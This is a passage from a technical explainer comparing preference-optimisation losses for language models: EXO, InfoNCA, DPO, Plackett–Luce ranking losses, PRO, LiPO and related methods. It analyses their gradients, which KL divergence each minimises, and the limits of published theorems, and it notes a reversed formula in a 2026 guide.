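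The distinction between π_θ and π̃_θ matters for a restricted policy, because developers deploy π_θ but the loss measures the fit of π̃_θ. If π_θ produces a response a thousand times less often than μ does, the response's weight in the policy softmax before normalisation is 0.001 at β_π = 1 but 0.5 at β_π = 0.1. A low β_π therefore makes the difference look much smaller, and the restricted policy whose tempered version fits best may not have the lowest KL(π_θ || π*). The "exact" in EXO's name thus refers to the objective for the tempered policy, which matches the ordinary RL objective only at β_π = 1.

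### The gradient for each score

The derivative of the softmax is ∂p_i/∂s_k = p_i(1 − p_k) when i = k, and −p_i p_k otherwise. Applying it to the loss gives

∂L/∂s_k = p_k(log(p_k/q_k) + 1) − p_k Σ_i p_i(log(p_i/q_i) + 1).

The two contributions from the ones cancel because the p_i sum to one, leaving

∂L/∂s_k = p_k(log(p_k/q_k) − KL(p || q)).

KL(p || q) is the average of the log ratios log(p_i/q_i), weighted by p, so the bracket compares one response's log ratio with that average. Gradient descent raises a response's score if its log ratio is below the average, which means that p_k is less than q_k exp(KL(p || q)). InfoNCA raises a score only if p_k is less than q_k. In the four-response example, before training and with β_r = 1, EXO raises the second response's score and InfoNCA does not.

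| Reward | log(p/q) | EXO gradient | InfoNCA gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.946 | −0.375 | −0.394 |
| 1 | 0.054 | −0.125 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 1.054 | 0.125 | 0.163 |
| −1 | 2.054 | 0.375 | 0.218 |

EXO raises the second response's score, while InfoNCA slightly lowers it. If the scores could move independently, one EXO step of size 1 would change them to 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375, reducing the reverse divergence from 0.554 to 0.285.

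EXO's gradients are evenly spaced because all the scores are zero before training, which reduces the gradient to −(r_k − r̄)/(Kβ_r), where r̄ is the mean reward of the candidates. EXO's first step therefore raises the score of every response with an above-average reward, in proportion to how far that reward exceeds the mean.

EXO's first step is very close to a standard RL update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used RL method that samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. For these four responses, this gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, which are proportional to EXO's first step.

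The resemblance continues after the first step, in a modified form. Writing a_k = r_k/β_r − s_k, EXO's gradient is

∂L/∂s_k = −p_k(a_k − Σ_i p_i a_i).

The quantity a_k is the scaled reward minus a penalty for how far the response's probability has risen above its value under μ, and the sum is a baseline. Unlike GRPO, EXO can keep using the original candidates from μ, because the factor p_k reweights them as the policy changes.

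Ji and colleagues call KL(p || q) the "distributional gap" and the log ratio a "point-wise correction". If a response already has p_k = q_k but the others do not match, its gradient is −p_k KL(p || q), so EXO still raises its score. This doesn't create a false optimum, because the gradient is zero at finite scores only if every log ratio equals the average. Since both distributions sum to one, that is possible only if p = q.

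The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the model's parameters as β_π Σ_k p_k(log(p_k/q_k) − KL(p || q)) ∇log π_θ(y_k|x). Ji and colleagues print this formula without the factor β_π. The omission changes the size of the gradient but not its direction, and it probably matters little because they used the Adam optimiser, which largely compensates for the overall scale of gradients.

### Preference pairs and smoothed labels

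Many datasets record only which of two responses a judge chose, with no rewards from which to compute q. DPO can use labels of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, but EXO can't, because the reverse divergence would contain the term p_l log(p_l/0), where p_l is the rejected response's share of the policy softmax. This term is infinite for any policy that gives the rejected response some probability.

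Ji and colleagues therefore smooth the labels to 1−ε and ε, with ε = 0.001 in all their experiments. Let u = s_w − s_l be the score margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. The policy softmax is then σ(u) and σ(−u), and the loss is

L_pair = σ(u) log(σ(u)/(1−ε)) + σ(−u) log(σ(−u)/ε).

It reaches zero when σ(u) = 1−ε, at a margin of

u* = log((1−ε)/ε).

For ε = 0.001, the optimal margin is log 999, or about 6.9. DPO with hard labels has no finite optimum. The finite margin comes from smoothing, not the direction of the divergence, because forward KL with the same smoothed labels also has its minimum at 6.9.

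A finite margin can still imply an extreme policy. At β_π = 0.5, reaching a margin of 6.9 means multiplying the chosen response's odds against the rejected one by 999², or about a million. At β_π = 0.1, which Ji and colleagues used for an experiment on film reviews, the factor is 999¹⁰, or about 10³⁰. Training may well stop long before the odds change that much.

The smoothed label is also the same for every pair, however strong the preference. This can make the targets inconsistent when comparisons overlap. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, the margin between A and C is the sum of the other two, so the three margins can't all be 6.9, even with a fully flexible policy. Labels computed from rewards avoid this problem because differences between rewards add up in the same way as differences between scores.

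Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, express both directions as cases of one loss over a candidate set, Σ_i q_i f(p_i/q_i), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives EXO's loss, and f(t) = −log t gives forward KL. For preference pairs with smoothed labels, they show that the forward KL loss becomes DPO's loss as the smoothing parameter ε approaches zero. In the same limit, EXO's loss grows without bound at any fixed margin.

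Papers name the EXO and DPO divergences differently, so the formulas are a safer guide than the names. Han and colleagues call EXO's divergence "forward" and DPO's "reverse", the opposite of Ji and colleagues' usage, and explain in a footnote that they write the policy first in every divergence. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025), which also treats Han and colleagues' family as an extension of EXO, keeps the name "reverse KL" for EXO's loss.

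### When the policy is confidently wrong

Differentiating the pairwise loss with respect to the margin gives

dL_pair/du = σ(u)σ(−u)(u − u*).

The DPO loss, −log σ(u), has derivative −σ(−u). The table compares the two derivatives at ε = 0.001. A negative gradient means training increases the margin.

| Score margin u | Chosen response's share σ(u) | EXO gradient | DPO gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
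| −10 | 0.00005 | −0.0008 | −1.000 |
| −5 | 0.007 | −0.079 | −0.993 |
| −2 | 0.119 | −0.935 | −0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −1.727 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.515 | −0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.013 | −0.007 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0 | −0.001 |

At the start of training, EXO's gradient is more than three times DPO's. But if the policy comes to strongly favour the rejected response, DPO's gradient approaches −1, which Roitman describes as focusing learning on the pairs that the model gets wrong. EXO's gradient instead approaches zero, because σ(u)σ(−u) shrinks much faster than u − u* grows. At a margin of −10, DPO's gradient is about 1,300 times EXO's.

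Reverse KL weights each response by its probability under the policy, so a response with a probability near zero hardly affects the loss. RL has a similar weakness, since a policy that never produces a good response gets no reward for it.

The effect also appears with more than two candidates. If the scores in the four-response example are −6, 0, 0 and 0, the best response's share of the policy softmax is 0.0008. InfoNCA's gradient for that response is −0.643 and EXO's is −0.0066, about a hundredth as large. EXO mostly raises the second-best response's score instead (gradient −0.331), while InfoNCA lowers that score (gradient 0.096).

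Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, encountered the same property when they adapted the pairwise loss to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. Their margin is an average over possible sequences of steps. To get a loss they could compute one step at a time, they needed the pairwise loss to be convex in the margin, but it is convex only on an interval, which runs from about −0.28 to 7.9 for ε = 0.001. Below that interval, EXO's gradient weakens as the policy becomes more wrong.

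Li, Xu and colleagues argue that training stays inside the interval, because the margin starts near zero and the loss pushes it up towards u*. This is true of a pair trained on its own, but in a real model, updates for other pairs can push its margin down. At β_π = 0.5, a margin of −5 requires the chosen response's log ratio to be 10 below the rejected one's. For two responses of 200 tokens, that is an average difference of only 0.05 per token. At β_π = 0.1, the difference is 0.25 per token, so a lower β_π makes the flat region harder to reach. More smoothing lowers u* but doesn't remove the flat region. Li, Xu and colleagues used ε = 0.01 for two of their models and 0.1 for a third, which puts u* at 4.6 and 2.2 respectively.

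A weak gradient can help when a label is wrong. If a judge picked the worse response by mistake, a policy that strongly favours the better one looks confidently wrong. DPO then applies a nearly full-strength gradient against the policy's preference, while EXO's gradient is small. The loss is the same whether the label or the policy is mistaken, so whether the weak gradient helps overall depends on which mistake is more common in the data.

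### A reversed formula in a 2026 guide

Roitman's guide describes EXO correctly as minimising reverse KL between the policy and the target, but then prints the following approximation for preference pairs, in the notation used here:

−log σ(β log(μ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_w|x)) − β log(μ(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_l|x))).

Each log ratio is inverted relative to a policy score. With β as the coefficient of the score, the expression equals −log σ(−u), the DPO loss with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Its derivative in u, σ(u), is always positive, so gradient descent lowers the margin u without limit and trains the model to prefer the rejected response. Roitman comments that the roles of π_θ and μ are swapped relative to DPO, but swapping them inside the log ratios does not reverse a KL divergence. The formula also omits ε, without which the pairwise EXO loss is infinite.

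Applying the printed EXO formula to Roitman's numerical example for DPO shows the error. The chosen response has a score of 0.08 and the rejected one −0.03, so the margin is 0.11 in the right direction. The formula gives a loss of 0.75 for this policy and 0.64 for one with a margin of −0.11, so it favours the policy that ranks the pair wrongly. The loss of Ji and colleagues, with ε = 0.001, is 2.57 for the first policy and 2.95 for the second, which is the correct order. Roitman's accompanying code uses the "exo_pair" loss from TRL, a software library for training language models, instead of the printed formula.

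## What do Plackett–Luce and other ranking losses match?

A judge who reads several responses often ranks them instead of scoring them. DPO can use such a ranking only by splitting it into pairs. The Plackett–Luce model assigns a probability to the whole ranking, and Rafailov and colleagues use it in an appendix to extend DPO to lists. The resulting loss is closely related to softmax matching if judges produce rankings the way the model assumes, but it behaves quite differently if a developer produces the rankings by sorting rewards.

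### Ranking as repeated choice

Under Plackett–Luce, a judge ranks K responses by choosing repeatedly without replacement. The judge picks a favourite from all K with softmax probabilities, sets it aside, picks a favourite from the rest in the same way, and continues until one response is left. If y₁, …, y_K are the responses in ranked order, best first, the probability of the ranking is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K) = ∏_{k=1}^{K−1} exp(r_k) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} exp(r_j).

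With K = 2, the Plackett–Luce model is the Bradley–Terry model. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, also describe Plackett–Luce as adding independent Gumbel noise to each reward and then sorting the totals.

In the four-response example, a Plackett–Luce judge picks the response with reward 2 first with probability 0.644. From the remaining three, the judge picks the response with reward 1 with probability 0.665, and then prefers reward 0 to reward −1 with probability 0.731. The judge therefore sorts all four responses by reward with probability 0.313, the product of these three probabilities. This is the most likely of the 24 possible orders. The order with the top two swapped has a probability of 0.146, and the exact reverse has a probability of 0.0008.

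The listwise DPO loss follows from the same substitution as the pairwise one, with Z(x) cancelling separately at each choice. With the trainable policy in place of π*, the negative log-likelihood of a ranking is

L_PL = −Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} log[exp(s_k) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} exp(s_j)],

where the s_k are the policy scores, with β_π = β.

The term for k = 1 is −log p₁, where p is the policy softmax over the whole candidate set. This is InfoNCA's loss with the entire label on the top-ranked response. Some methods use only this term. *STAIF* (2026), on following complex instructions, trains on one good response against several unranked bad ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* that this term alone is InfoNCE, a standard loss in contrastive learning.

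The policy scores also determine which policy the loss favours. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) applies the first choice to all possible responses and obtains a policy proportional to exp(r), without a reference policy. Listwise DPO applies the softmax to log ratios, so its optimum is the target policy, which is proportional to μ exp(r/β).

### When judges follow the model

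Suppose that judges really do draw their rankings from Plackett–Luce with rewards r. Write P_r for that distribution over rankings and P_s for the one that the policy scores imply. The expected loss is a cross-entropy, which separates as InfoNCA's does:

E[L_PL] = H(P_r) + KL(P_r || P_s).

Listwise DPO then minimises a forward KL, but between distributions over K! rankings instead of K responses. Because each ranking is a sequence of choices, the chain rule for KL divergence splits it into one term per choice:

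KL(P_r || P_s) = Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} E[KL(q^(k) || p^(k))].

Here q^(k) and p^(k) are the reward softmax and the policy softmax, each recomputed over the responses that the judge has not yet ranked. The expectation is over the set of unranked responses. At k = 1 no response has been ranked, so the term is KL(q || p), the divergence that InfoNCA minimises with β_r = 1.

Before training, the three terms in the four-response example are 0.439, 0.350 and 0.182, which sum to 0.970. The expected loss starts at log 24, or 3.178, and cannot go below 2.208.

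The later terms don't move the optimum of a fully flexible policy. If the two softmaxes agree on the full set, they agree on every subset, because removing a response leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. The later terms do change how the loss weighs different errors. In 64% of rankings, the second choice is among the three worst responses. Training a restricted policy on full rankings therefore puts more weight than InfoNCA does on ordering poor responses correctly, possibly at the expense of good ones.

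In return, each ranking gives more information than a first choice, which shows only that one response came out ahead of the others. The full order also gives evidence about the gaps among the rest. This matters when the developer has no rewards and must learn everything from judges. A developer who has the rewards can compute q exactly, so a ranking adds no information.

### When sorting produces the order

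Developers produce many of the rankings in alignment research by sorting responses by reward model score, without using judges. Wang and colleagues also define a ranking this way in their theoretical setup. The data then contain the same order every time, whereas a Plackett–Luce judge would have ranked the four responses differently in 69% of cases.

The loss no longer has a finite optimum. If the policy scores equal the rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, the sorted ranking has probability 0.313 and the loss is −log 0.313, or 1.16. Doubling every gap between scores raises the probability to 0.66 and lowers the loss to 0.41. With gaps of 5 between neighbours, the loss is 0.02. The loss approaches zero only as the gaps approach infinity, so in practice the length of training or the limits of the model determine how large the gaps become.

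Sorting responses by reward is the zero-temperature limit of Plackett–Luce, just as a hard label is the limit of a soft one. Judges' rankings can cause the same problem if each prompt has only one, but with enough rankings of the same responses, we could estimate the gaps between their rewards. Sorting the same rewards again gives the same ranking, so it adds no information about the gaps.

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin et al., 2024) illustrates the lost information with two lists of labels, (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). A loss that uses only the order treats them identically. If the labels are rewards and the temperature is 0.1, Plackett–Luce gives the sorted order a probability of 0.985 for the first list and 0.193 for the second, compared with 0.167 by chance. The sorted order is therefore a reasonable summary of the first list, but it presents the near-tie in the second as a firm ranking.

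The gradient also differs from those of InfoNCA and EXO. At the start of training, when all scores are zero, the choices have uniform probabilities of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. For the sorted ranking, this gives

| Reward | Plackett–Luce gradient, sorted order | InfoNCA gradient | EXO gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.750 | −0.394 | −0.375 |
| 1 | −0.417 | 0.013 | −0.125 |
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.125 |
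| −1 | 1.083 | 0.218 | 0.375 |

A negative gradient again means that training raises the score. The gradient with the largest magnitude lowers the score of the worst response, which appears in all three denominators and is never the chosen one, whereas InfoNCA's raises the score of the best response.

A developer who has rewards can avoid the problem by adding fresh Gumbel noise to r/β_r before each sort. The rankings then follow a Plackett–Luce distribution, and the expected loss is again a forward KL with a finite optimum. The developer can also compute that KL directly, without sampling rankings, which is the idea behind an older method for ranking documents.

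### ListMLE and ListNet

Researchers working on document ranking for search engines had compared these losses well before anyone used them on language models. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008) introduced ListMLE in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*. ListMLE fits a scoring function by maximising the Plackett–Luce likelihood of a known correct order. With policy scores in place of document scores, the loss is listwise DPO. They compared ListMLE with ListNet, which Cao and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. ListNet converts the correct labels into scores, forms one Plackett–Luce distribution from these and another from the model's scores, and minimises the divergence between them, KL(P_r || P_s).

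Xia and colleagues regard ListNet's finite optimum as a defect. For two documents, ListNet's loss falls until the score gap equals the label gap and then rises, so it penalises a correct ranking when the score gap is too large. ListMLE's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The objection makes sense for a search engine, which uses scores only to sort documents, so a larger gap in the right direction does no harm. But in alignment, the gap between two policy scores determines how much more often the model produces one response than the other. A loss that always rewards a larger gap will drive the policy past its target if training continues long enough.

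Their experiment does show a problem with ListNet, though. They generated lists of 15 points with a known order and gave ListNet scores computed from each point's position in the list. Across five formulas for those scores, the share of test lists that ListNet ranked perfectly varied from 77% to 92%, while ListMLE needed no formula and reached 92%. The choice among formulas was arbitrary because only the order was known. When real rewards are available, the corresponding formula is r/β_r, and the choice of β_r helps set the β of the target policy.

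Xia and colleagues also object that ListNet's computation grows with the factorial of the list length, since eight responses already have 40,320 orders. Splitting the divergence into choices reduces this considerably, because each term depends only on which responses remain, not on the order in which the others were removed. Eight responses have 247 subsets with at least two members, so the exact divergence would take little computation at the list sizes common in alignment. In their experiment, Xia and colleagues used a simpler version of ListNet that keeps only the first choice. With policy scores on the model side and r/β_r on the label side, that version is InfoNCA.

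### PRO has no reference policy

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same product of choices to language models. Its method, PRO, treats the best response as the positive example and the rest as negatives, then drops the best response and repeats. Liu and colleagues state that their ListMLE loss is equivalent to both listwise DPO and PRO, but they prove only the equivalence to listwise DPO.

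The two methods use different scores. PRO's is the average log-probability per token,

s_PRO(x,y) = (1/|y|) log π_θ(y|x),

where |y| is the length of the response. There is no division by μ, so matching the policy softmax to the rewards doesn't lead to the target policy π*. Under rankings that really followed Plackett–Luce, PRO's optimum would make the average log-probability equal to the reward plus a constant. Two responses with equal rewards would then have equal log-probabilities per token. At −0.5 per token, a response of 50 tokens would be about 70 billion times as likely as one of 100 tokens.

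PRO also adds a supervised loss on the best response, with a weight of 0.05(K−1)², which is 0.05 for pairs and 0.45 for four responses. This term anchors the absolute probability of the best response, which may help prevent the kind of collapse seen in the *ECHO* experiments.

Song and colleagues recognise that sorting discards the reward gaps, and they note that a response only slightly worse than the current best should be penalised less than a much worse one. They therefore give each comparison its own temperature. When response k is the positive example, they multiply the score of each lower-ranked response i by the gap r_k − r_i, and the score of response k by the largest of those gaps.

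The reward gaps now affect how strongly training pushes on each response, but the whole label still goes to the top response, so the loss still has no finite optimum. Adding the same constant to every score also now changes the loss, because the constant no longer cancels. If all four responses in the example have an average log-probability of −1, the multiplied scores are −3 for the best response and −1, −2 and −3 for the others, which gives the best response only 8% of the softmax instead of 25%. If they all have an average of −0.5, its share is 16%. The loss therefore depends partly on how much probability the model assigns to the four responses overall, regardless of how it ranks them.

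### What the labels in LiPO mean

Liu and colleagues compare losses from document ranking using the same labels. They sample eight responses to each prompt from the reference policy and use an 11-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that each response beats each of the others. A response's label ψ is its average win probability over the set.

One of their baselines is a softmax cross-entropy, which they identify with the method of Chen and colleagues. Its formula, printed without the minus sign that a loss needs, uses the labels

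ψ_k / Σ_j ψ_j.

This normalises the labels linearly, whereas InfoNCA exponentiates the rewards first. For the list (0.99, 0.50, 0.01), linear normalisation gives 0.66, 0.333 and 0.007. A reward softmax gives 0.503, 0.308 and 0.189 at a temperature of 1, and 0.993, 0.007 and 0.0001 at 0.1. Adding a constant to every label changes the linear version but not the reward softmax. With negative values, the linear version does not give valid probabilities. For example, rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 would become 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

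The baseline is equivalent to InfoNCA with log ψ as the reward and a temperature of 1, which is an unusual choice. If opposite win probabilities sum to one and a response beats itself half the time, the eight labels sum to 4. The highest possible label is then 7.5/8, so even a response that is certain to beat all the others gets only 23% of the distribution. InfoNCA at a low temperature would give it nearly all of the distribution. The optimum is still extreme because β_π is 0.05, so matching raises each ratio of labels to the 20th power.

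ψ also depends on the other candidates, so the same two responses can have one ratio of labels in a strong set and a different ratio in a weak one. No single policy can then match both sets. A reward that depends only on the prompt and the response doesn't cause this conflict. For these reasons, the weak results that Liu and colleagues report for their softmax baseline are not a test of InfoNCA.

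Their preferred method, LiPO-λ, uses the label values in another way. It applies the DPO loss to every pair in the list, multiplied by a weight that comes from a method called LambdaLoss:

Δ_ij = |2^ψ_i − 2^ψ_j| × |1/log(1+ρ_i) − 1/log(1+ρ_j)|,

where ρ_i is the position of response i when the policy's current scores determine the order. The first factor grows with the difference between the labels, and the second gives more weight to mistakes near the top. Together they measure how much swapping the two responses would change discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure of ranking quality from web search. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) trains language models on a normalised version of the same measure.

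LambdaLoss does distinguish Liu and colleagues' two lists. If the positions are the same, the pair of top and bottom responses gets about 50 times as much weight in (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) as in (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). But the label gap affects only a pair's weight and does not set a target for its scores. Each pair's loss still falls as its score gap grows, so with enough training a flexible policy would push the scores in both lists apart without limit. LiPO-λ did better than the other losses in their experiments, which suggests that using reward gaps as weights is useful even without a target distribution to match.

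### Other models of how judges choose

Tang and Feng treat Plackett–Luce as one of many possible choice models. Their framework, ranked choice preference optimisation (RCPO), works with any suitable model of how people choose from a set. It replaces the model's rewards with DPO's log ratios and maximises the likelihood of the observed choices. If judges rank only their top k responses, the Plackett–Luce version keeps only the first k factors of the product.

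Their main alternative is Mallows-RMJ, in which the probability of choosing a response depends only on its position in an underlying order. For four responses, from best to worst, the probabilities are proportional to 1, φ, φ² and φ³, for some φ between 0 and 1. At φ = 0.5, they are 0.533, 0.267, 0.133 and 0.067, whatever the rewards. Liu and colleagues' two lists would therefore look alike even with unlimited judges. In Mallows-RMJ, reward gaps have no effect on choices by construction, whereas Plackett–Luce loses them only when someone sorts the data.

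Tang and Feng replace a step function with a logistic one to make the method trainable. For a pair, the loss is proportional to σ(−u), where u is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The loss has no finite optimum, and its gradient, like EXO's, nearly vanishes when the policy scores the preferred response far below the other.

Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the top two of five responses, as judged by a reward model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical prompts, DPO on pairs taken from each ranking had a win rate of 29.6% against an older GPT-4 model, compared with 35.8% for the Plackett–Luce loss and 37.2% for Mallows-RMJ. Modelling the whole order therefore helped considerably on the same rankings, although Liu and colleagues had found listwise DPO no better than DPO on all pairs.

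Longer rankings made much less difference. With Mallows-RMJ, using the top one, two, three or four of the five responses gave 36.3%, 37.2%, 37.7% and 37.4%, all within the margin of error. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker responses is harder to judge and so adds noise. Near-ties like those in Liu and colleagues' second list would have that effect.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, discard near-ties, keeping only rankings in which neighbouring rewards are well separated. Their method, f-RPO, also minimises a loss that comes from a divergence, but the divergence is between a distribution that favours higher-ranked responses and one that favours lower-ranked responses, not between the policy and the target. They train the policy scores to tell these two distributions apart. At the optimum, the loss equals minus the divergence,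 which depends on the data and not on the policy.

With two candidates, the scores in the reverse-KL version of f-RPO converge to values that depend on a response's quantile rather than its reward. Let F be the fraction of responses worse than a given one. In a random pair, the higher-ranked response has a density proportional to F, and the lower-ranked one has a density proportional to 1 − F. The best score is the log of the ratio of these densities, log(F/(1−F)), which is 2.2 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th.

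Haldar and colleagues give the optimal policy as proportional to μ exp(s/β), which here is μ (F/(1−F))^(1/β). If μ also supplies the candidates, and utilities vary continuously as the theory assumes, the normalising sum is infinite for any β up to 1, so no such policy exists. The formula then shows only that probability should move towards the highest-ranked responses. The total-variation version pushes each score towards plus or minus infinity, so it separates better responses from worse ones without ordering them within each group. The proof that f-RPO preserves rankings allows for such ties. In experiments on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, both versions still ranked responses more accurately than listwise DPO and Mallows-RMJ, and produced better text.

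All these methods assume that one underlying order or reward describes all judges. In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead fit a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, one for each group of judges. They alternate between estimating which group produced each ranking and retraining each group's model on the rankings assigned to it. They report average improvements of 43.7% in identifying the groups and 15.2% in predicting rankings over a single Plackett–Luce model or a mixture of Bradley–Terry models.

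Short rankings can make the groups impossible to recover. Suppose half the judges rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. If each judge ranks only three of the four, the data are the same as if the groups' orders were A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. More generally, different mixtures of g groups can produce identical data whenever each ranking has at most 2g − 1 responses, so pairwise comparisons aren't enough to identify even two groups.

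MoPLEx lengthens the rankings by generating extra responses from the base model and placing them, unordered, below the ones that judges ranked. In a check with trained ranking models, over 81% of the extra responses scored below the existing ones. The paper proves that enough extra responses make the groups identifiable, but only for rankings in which any response can reach the top. In the training data, the extra responses are always at the bottom, whichever group the judge belongs to. Two mixtures that produce identical short rankings therefore also produce identical lengthened ones, so any improvement has to come from the added assumption that the extra responses are worse or from patterns that the language model shares across prompts.

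## Which KL divergence does each objective minimise?

For a single candidate set, InfoNCA minimises KL(q||p) and EXO minimises KL(p||q). These divergences compare distributions over a few candidates, whereas a policy is a distribution over all possible responses. Ji and colleagues prove two theorems connecting the candidate-set divergences to divergences between policies, but the theorems hold only as K goes to infinity and only for candidates from μ.

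The table takes β_π = 1 and β_r = β wherever rewards are available. For other values, the tempered policy replaces π_θ, and the target computed with β_r replaces π*.

| Loss | On the candidate set | Over all responses, as K grows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA | Forward KL | Forward KL | K samples from μ, with rewards as soft labels |
| EXO with rewards | Reverse KL | Reverse KL | Same as InfoNCA |
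| f-PO with rewards | Any chosen f-divergence | The same f-divergence | Same as InfoNCA |
| Plackett–Luce, first choice only | Forward KL | Forward KL | K samples from μ, and judges who follow the model |
| Plackett–Luce, full ranking | Forward KL over K! rankings | An average of forward KLs over a changing pool | Same as for the first choice |
| Plackett–Luce, order sorted by reward | Cross-entropy with hard labels | No KL to π* | No finite optimum |
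| DPO on pairs | Forward KL over two outcomes | None, since K stays at 2 | Judges who follow Bradley–Terry |
| EXO on pairs | Reverse KL over two outcomes | None, since K stays at 2 | Labels smoothed to 1−ε and ε |

### From candidate sets to all responses

Theorem 3.2 of Ji and colleagues concerns EXO. As K → ∞, for any parameters θ,

∇L_EXO = ∇E_x[KL(π_θ || π*)] = −(1/β) ∇J.

Theorem 3.3 concerns a loss that they present as a generalised form of DPO. It is the same loss as InfoNCA's, and in the same limit

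∇L_InfoNCA = ∇E_x[KL(π* || π_θ)].

These results hold for any parameters, not only at the optimum, so they apply at every point in training and to restricted policies as well as flexible ones.

Both proofs reverse the self-normalisation step in the derivation of EXO. With w = π_θ/μ and v = π*/μ as before, Ji and colleagues replace the sums Σ_j w_j and Σ_j v_j in the two softmaxes with K, which each sum approximates when K is large. EXO's loss becomes

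(1/K) Σ_i w_i log(w_i/v_i),

which is an ordinary sample average with expectation KL(π_θ||π*).

The same replacement turns InfoNCA's cross-entropy into −(1/K) Σ_i v_i log(w_i/K), whose expectation is

log K + KL(π* || π_θ) − KL(π* || μ).

The loss has no finite limit, because log K keeps growing. But neither log K nor the last term depends on θ, so the loss has the same gradient as the forward KL.

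The argument is slightly loose. Ji and colleagues justify the replacement by calling the sample average unbiased as K → ∞, but the proof requires convergence. A sample average is unbiased at every K, while a ratio of two averages generally isn't. The proof also has to exchange the limit with an expectation and a derivative. This is valid for a model with a maximum response length and no zero probabilities, because there are finitely many responses and all the ratios are bounded. However, the bounds may be extremely large, and the theorems give no rate of convergence, so a developer can't use them to determine whether four responses, or even four million, would come close to the limit.

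In this limit, InfoNCA becomes supervised fine-tuning on samples from μ, each weighted by v = exp(r/β)/Z(x), because the gradient of the forward KL is −E_μ[v ∇log π_θ]. At finite K, InfoNCA has a second term that lowers each response's probability in proportion to p_i. As K grows, that term tends to the average of ∇log π_θ under the policy, which is zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) similarly interprets fine-tuning only on high-reward responses as approximate forward KL minimisation.

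### Does DPO minimise forward KL?

Ji and colleagues conclude from Theorem 3.3 that DPO minimises the forward KL to the optimal policy. They add the qualification "in its general form" in their conclusion section, but not in their abstract or introduction, and later papers have tended to omit it. Li, Xu and colleagues, for example, write that DPO "optimizes a forward KL divergence" and attribute its weaknesses to that.

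The general form uses soft labels and K responses sampled from μ, with K taken to infinity, whereas ordinary DPO uses two responses and a hard label. The difference in labels is the smaller problem, because hard labels from many Bradley–Terry judges average out to soft ones. The difference in the number of responses is harder to overcome, because K remains 2 however many pairs are collected.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what ordinary DPO minimises when the judges follow Bradley–Terry. For each pair of responses, take the true probability that the first beats the second and the probability implied by the policy scores. DPO minimises

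Σ n(y,y′) KL(true outcome || implied outcome),

where n(y,y′) is the number of times the dataset compares that pair. Each term is a forward KL in the terminology used here, although Gopalan and colleagues call it "reverse-KL". The distributions inside it have only two outcomes, however, and the weights come from whoever assembled the dataset.

A flexible policy can make every term zero, and then it equals π*, but for a restricted policy the weights matter a great deal. Gopalan and colleagues construct an example with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy is uniform, and the trained policy must have probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Most of the comparisons in their dataset are between the first and third responses. If all of them are, and β = 1, DPO settles at θ = 1, which fits that comparison exactly. The probability of the best response then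 falls from 33% to 9%, and the mean reward falls from 2 to 1.85, despite perfect labels and unlimited data.

Minimising KL(π*||π_θ) over the same family gives θ = −0.68 and raises the probability of the best response to 57%. So ordinary DPO and forward KL minimisation can move a policy in opposite directions.

Pairwise EXO also has K = 2, with smoothed labels in place of rewards, so Theorem 3.2 does not show that it minimises KL(π_θ||π*). If pairwise EXO does better than DPO in an experiment, the two theorems can't explain why.

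### Later choices in a ranking

The Plackett–Luce loss sums one term for each choice a judge makes. At the first choice, all K candidates are independent samples from μ and the average label is q, so Theorem 3.3 applies directly. At the second choice, the remaining responses are no longer independent samples from μ, because the judge has already removed a favourite and good responses are more likely to be missing.

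Removing any fixed number of responses makes no difference in the limit. If judges ranked only their top three, the gradient would tend to three times that of the forward KL as the candidate set grew. But a full ranking has K−1 choices, and most come after the judge has removed a substantial share of the good responses. Suppose the candidates are a large number of samples from the earlier four-response example, a quarter of them with each reward. After a judge has ranked half of them, responses with reward 2 make up only 3% of those left, and responses with reward −1 make up 44%.

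The full loss divided by K therefore tends to an average of many forward KLs, plus terms that don't depend on θ. Each KL compares the policy with the target after replacing μ with the thinned-out pool at one point in the ranking. They are all zero at π*.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the partition function cancels at every stage. This cancellation does not turn the later stages into KL(π*||π_θ). *Modeling Label Ambiguity for Neural List-Wise Learning to Rank* (2017) describes the first-choice version of ListNet as the usual one. With policy scores, that version keeps only the first-stage term, which is the one with a simple limit.

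### A family that contains both directions

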